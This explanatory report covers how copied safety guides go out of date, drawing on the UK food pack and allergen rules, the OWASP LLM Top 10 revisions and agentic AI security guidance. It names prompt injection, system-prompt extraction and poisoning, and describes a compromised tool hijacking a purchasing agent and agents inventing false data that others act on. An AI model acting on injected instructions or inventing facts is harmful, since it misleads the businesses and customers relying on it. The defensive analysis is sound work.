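Staff can follow every line of a guide and still miss a danger because the guide is old. A long technical document usually has one official address and a version number, and many of its readers are specialists who watch for revisions. But people print short guides, paste them into staff handbooks or teach them on courses, and the publisher can't recall those copies. For example, the Australian and New Zealand small-business guide has changed online since January 2026. A charity that had pasted the January checklist into its handbook couldn't tell from that copy that the guide had changed.

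A copy can also go out of date because the technology or the law has changed, even if nobody has edited the source, as happened in a well-documented case in food safety.

### Twenty years with the same food pack

In April 2026, West Norfolk Council in England reported in *Safer Food Better Business*, a notice to local businesses, that some caterers were still using the original 2006 edition of the British food pack built around the four Cs. The council warned that this edition lacks later additions, including those on allergens.

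The council doesn't date that addition, but caterers needed it by 13 December 2014, when new rules on allergen information took effect, according to New Food's *SME food allergen labelling guidance published* (2014). The rules cover 14 allergens and apply to loose food as well as packaged food. By April 2026, a café with only the 2006 pack had gone more than 11 years without written guidance on a legal duty. It would also have missed Natasha's Law, a later rule that Kensington and Chelsea Council's *Allergens and labelling* describes. Under this law, food that a business packs on site before the customer chooses it, such as a wrapped sandwich, must have a full list of ingredients with the allergens. A café that followed the old pack's instructions on cooking, chilling and cleaning could still sell a nut sauce to someone with a nut allergy.

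West Norfolk's notice shows that old packs survive, but not how many. Some of their owners probably learned about allergens elsewhere. The Food Standards Agency's *UK food businesses report improved practices in allergen management* (2022) describes a survey of 2,303 businesses, the vast majority of which said they provided allergen information. The answers are self-reported, but they suggest that a new rule can reach small kitchens when it comes with a legal deadline, publicity and inspections.

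Replacing the pack also takes work. It has more than 100 colour pages, which the council admits may be costly to print at home. Owners who have filled in the old pack have written their own methods on many of the sheets and would have to copy them into the new edition, so replacing it may be hardest for the businesses that took it most seriously.

West Norfolk found the old packs because its officers inspect kitchens and ask to see the paperwork. No one checks which edition of an AI checklist a florist is using, so an outdated copy could go unnoticed.

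### Ten places on the list

A further problem with a fixed-length list is that its editors can add a risk only by removing or merging another. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an online community that publishes free security guidance, keeps a list of the ten most critical risks in software built on large language models. For the 2023 edition, it cut 43 proposed threats to ten through several rounds of voting (OWASP, 2023). OWASP wrote the list for developers, data scientists and security experts, but anyone can easily copy its ten short headings.

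The table shows what became of each entry in OWASP's *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps* and then in the current edition, from August 2026.

| 2023 entry | Place in 2023 | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | Kept |
| Insecure Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 | Renamed Improper Output Handling |
| Training Data Poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | Renamed Data and Model Poisoning |
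| Model Denial of Service | 4 | 10 | 6 | Widened into Unbounded Consumption |
| Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 5 | 3 | 4 | Renamed Supply Chain |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | Kept |
| Insecure Plugin Design | 7 | None | None | Dropped as an entry |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | Expanded |
| Overreliance | 9 | 9 | 7 | Replaced by Misinformation |
| Model Theft | 10 | 10 | 6 | Mostly merged into Unbounded Consumption |
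| None | None | 7 | 8 | System Prompt Leakage added |
| None | None | 8 | 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses added |

To make room for the two new entries, OWASP combined two old ones and dropped a third, Insecure Plugin Design, which covered add-ons that accept unsafe input or have weak access controls. The combined entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, explains that attackers who overload a system, run up its owner's bill or clone its model all benefit when they can make unlimited requests.

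OWASP (2024) said it added an entry on vectors and embeddings, which help systems look up documents before they answer, because users had asked for advice on such systems. It added another on system prompts, the developer's hidden instructions to a model, because users had asked for one after real incidents showed that attackers could extract these instructions. OWASP expanded Excessive Agency (giving a system more functions, permissions or freedom than its task needs) because developers were building systems that act with less human oversight. It moved supply-chain risks up the list because, according to the project's leader, quoted by Tripwire, they had been largely theoretical in 2023 but had since caused real disruption.

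The announcement doesn't explain why the plugin entry was dropped. Some of its subject fits under Excessive Agency, but someone who compared only the headings might think that plugins had become safe. Bias has no entry of its own either, although ReversingLabs reports that OWASP's survey before the revision found concerns about safety and bias.

Merging entries in a guide can affect people who have only the headings. OWASP listed overreliance as a separate risk in 2023. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes it as "a related issue", though the entry still includes training reviewers not to rely too much on the model. Specialists who read the full entry lose little, but a trainer who puts the ten headings on a slide now teaches that models produce false information, and may leave out that people tend to believe it. Australia's long national guidance also lost its coverage of overreliance when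 the government revised it in 2025.

### What the 2026 edition adds

For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked its experts' opinions against a record of real incidents for the first time. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's account of the changes, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The experts' votes still counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

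The two sources differed most usefully on the first and seventh entries. Experts voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting it hard, so that fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or victims didn't notice them. If defences do explain the low count, it is no reassurance to a small firm that has none.

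Misinformation, which is close to the housing charity's problem with invented deadlines, ranked near the bottom in the expert vote but near the top in the incident record. This difference is a reason for people who write short guides not to treat an expert ranking as a measure of harm. The incident ranking may not fit charities either, because it draws on vulnerability databases, which don't record what happens there.

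A risk's place on the list also depends on the other risks. Improper Output Handling, the risk of passing a model's output to other software without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth while OWASP widened the entry to cover more ways of causing damage. Invicti attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. One more new risk could have pushed it off the list without it becoming any less dangerous.

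OWASP got around the ten-entry limit by publishing a separate list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). It did so because companies had moved from experimenting with agents to using them, which brought a different class of threats. The original list covers models that are one component of an application, while the newer one covers models that act, using tools and a memory that lasts between sessions. The lists overlap, and OWASP intends people to use them together. The separate list has room for subjects that the original has no heading for, such as insecure communication between agents, which is an entry in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. But an organisation that still has a 2023 copy of "the OWASP Top 10" can't learn from it that a second list exists.

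### Guides for small organisations and AI agents

Much of the advice for small organisations assumes that someone asks a chatbot a question, reads the answer and decides what to do. If an upgrade lets the housing charity's assistant change client records and send replies without approval, the charity also needs to know what the assistant can access, which of its actions are irreversible, and whether it takes instructions from other agents.

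The table applies these tests to three guides for small organisations that were still in force in late 2026. Earlier sections discussed two of the guides. The third is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), a one-page guide for small businesses published in July. For comparison, the last row covers official guidance for larger organisations on agents.

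| Guidance | Permissions | Irreversible actions | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian and New Zealand small-business guide | No measure against manipulated output limits what a system can do | A person takes part in high-stakes decisions | Absent |
| Australia's short national guidance and screening questions | Left to a separate risk process for agentic AI, under "Next steps" | Ways to pause or override a system; the screening questions give "irreversible actions" as an example | Absent |
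| Small-business guide to AI-enabled attacks | Absent for the firm's own AI | Absent | Absent |
| Official guidance on agents | The minimum each task needs, checked at every request | A person approves them first | Limits on trust and handoffs between agents |

Australia's short national guidance is the best of the three small-organisation guides here, because it at least mentions agentic AI, but a charity using it would have to design its own risk process.

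The July guide is the newest, but it does not cover a firm's own agents. It is about defending against attackers who use AI, and it sensibly recommends installing updates automatically, switching off unused websites and asking who would notice a hack. An owner who looked only at the date, July 2026, could easily assume that the guide covers the main AI risks of that time.

Three guides are a small sample, and two of them come from the same agency. Others may do better.

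### The official guidance on agents

Larger organisations have had detailed advice since 1 May 2026, when six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and covers all three subjects at length.

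The agencies describe a purchasing agent with broad access to an organisation's email, contracts and payments. The organisation checks those permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker who breaks into a minor tool the agent uses then gains the agent's access and can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. The remedy is to give each agent only the access its task needs and to check that access at every request.

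The agencies require a person's approval before actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting important records. They also require that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. A short guide could easily omit this second condition.

The third subject is what happens when agents rely on one another. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an overloaded system starts producing false output, and other agents accept it as true and act on it. For example, a supplier's ordering agent might invent a delivery date, and a plumber's booking assistant might schedule six customers around it. Limiting access wouldn't prevent this, because each agent would be acting within its permissions.

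Much of the rest of the guidance isn't feasible for a small firm, including cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code. The guidance's long list of related resources has no version for small organisations. It also omits the existing Australian and New Zealand small-business guide, although agencies from both countries worked on both documents.

The nearest thing to a short version is a summary by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which New Business, a site for entrepreneurs, has reprinted. The summary's main advice is to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks. But it is for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or operates agents, and the action list in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* includes "threat-model the deployment". This means working out how someone could misuse or manipulate the system, which small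 organisations rarely manage to do.

A version for small organisations could start with four lines:

- Use agents only for tasks where a mistake would do little harm.
- Give an agent access only to the files and accounts that the task needs.
- Have a person approve anything you can't undo, including sending a message.
- Treat a message from another company's agent like an email from a stranger.

The first line would stop the housing charity from letting its assistant send replies about benefits on its own. Some organisations will find this line too strict and ignore it, so the other three have to make sense without it.

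### Expiry dates, versions and change notices

An expiry date is the only common remedy that works on paper alone. If the charity's checklist had "Replace after June 2027" printed at the top, a new employee could tell when it was out of date without visiting a website. West Norfolk uses a weaker form. The first question on its review checklist for caterers is whether they have the most recent version, with a space for the date they checked. The council also recommends a full review at least once a year, and whenever the menu, staff or equipment changes. The pack's own four-weekly review covers the owner's diary, so it can't reveal that the publisher has added a page.

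The council's experience shows why a date might help, but not whether owners would act on it. An expiry date could also lead an owner to throw the sheet away without getting a new one, which would leave them worse off because most of the rules will still be good. Safer wording would be "Check for a new edition after June 2027, and keep using this one until you have it."

Updating an online guide avoids the cost of printing, but readers see the changes only if they return to the page. OWASP (2026) reports that people downloaded its new list more than 10,000 times in the first 48 hours, and OWASP can't update those copies. The agencies' guidance on agents refers readers to OWASP's 2025 list, which was out of date three months later. Even specialists' documents therefore need version numbers in their references, so that readers can tell which version is meant.

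OWASP's 2026 edition handles references to other frameworks well. According to Invicti, it replaced the links under each entry with one appendix that matches all ten risks to nine other frameworks and gives each framework's version. When NIST finishes revising its AI framework, the appendix will still be correct for the version it names, and a careful reader will know to check the new version.

Change notices can save readers from comparing two editions. The Food Standards Agency's *Food allergen labelling and information requirements* (2020), a draft revision of its long allergen guidance, opens with a table that lists the paragraphs with new text on food packed on site. That suits an enforcement officer, but a café owner would find it more useful to read "If you wrap sandwiches before customers choose them, you now need a full ingredients label". Notices also go out of date. OWASP's *Top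 10 for LLMs and Gen AI Apps 2023-24* links to the "latest" risks for 2025, an edition that OWASP has since replaced. A link to a permanent "current edition" page would avoid this.

### What revision costs the reader

Every revision makes work for small organisations, and some of it is expensive. In August 2014, four months before the allergen rules took effect, *T&L Update 73* (BFFF, 2014) reported that many members of BFFF, a frozen food trade body, were worried about changing all their packaging and labels in time. BFFF persuaded trading standards officers to adopt advice on taking a proportionate approach to firms that hadn't quite finished. Changing a line on a checklist costs far less than reprinting labels, but someone still has to notice the change, understand it and tell the staff.

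Frequent revision also means that fewer people have the current edition. Suppose a fifth of a guide's users replace their copy each year, however often the publisher revises it. Just before a new edition comes out, 67% of users will have the current one if the guide is revised every five years, but only 20% if it is revised every year. Users with old copies are still better off under yearly revision, because their copies are missing less. But a manager and a new employee are more likely to work from different editions, and trainers have to rewrite their courses every year.

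Publishers could reduce the burden of updates by separating urgent changes from the rest. A change is urgent if following the old guide has become dangerous, as when AI assistants that used to draft messages start to send them. Better wording and new examples can wait for a fixed date each year. In a hypothetical example, a charity that uses four short guides, each revised twice a year, would spend 12 hours a year on updates if each one took 90 minutes to compare and explain to staff. If each guide had one yearly edition and one urgent notice that took 15 minutes, the total would be seven hours. If a list of changed lines cut the work on each yearly edition to 30 minutes, the total would fall to three hours.
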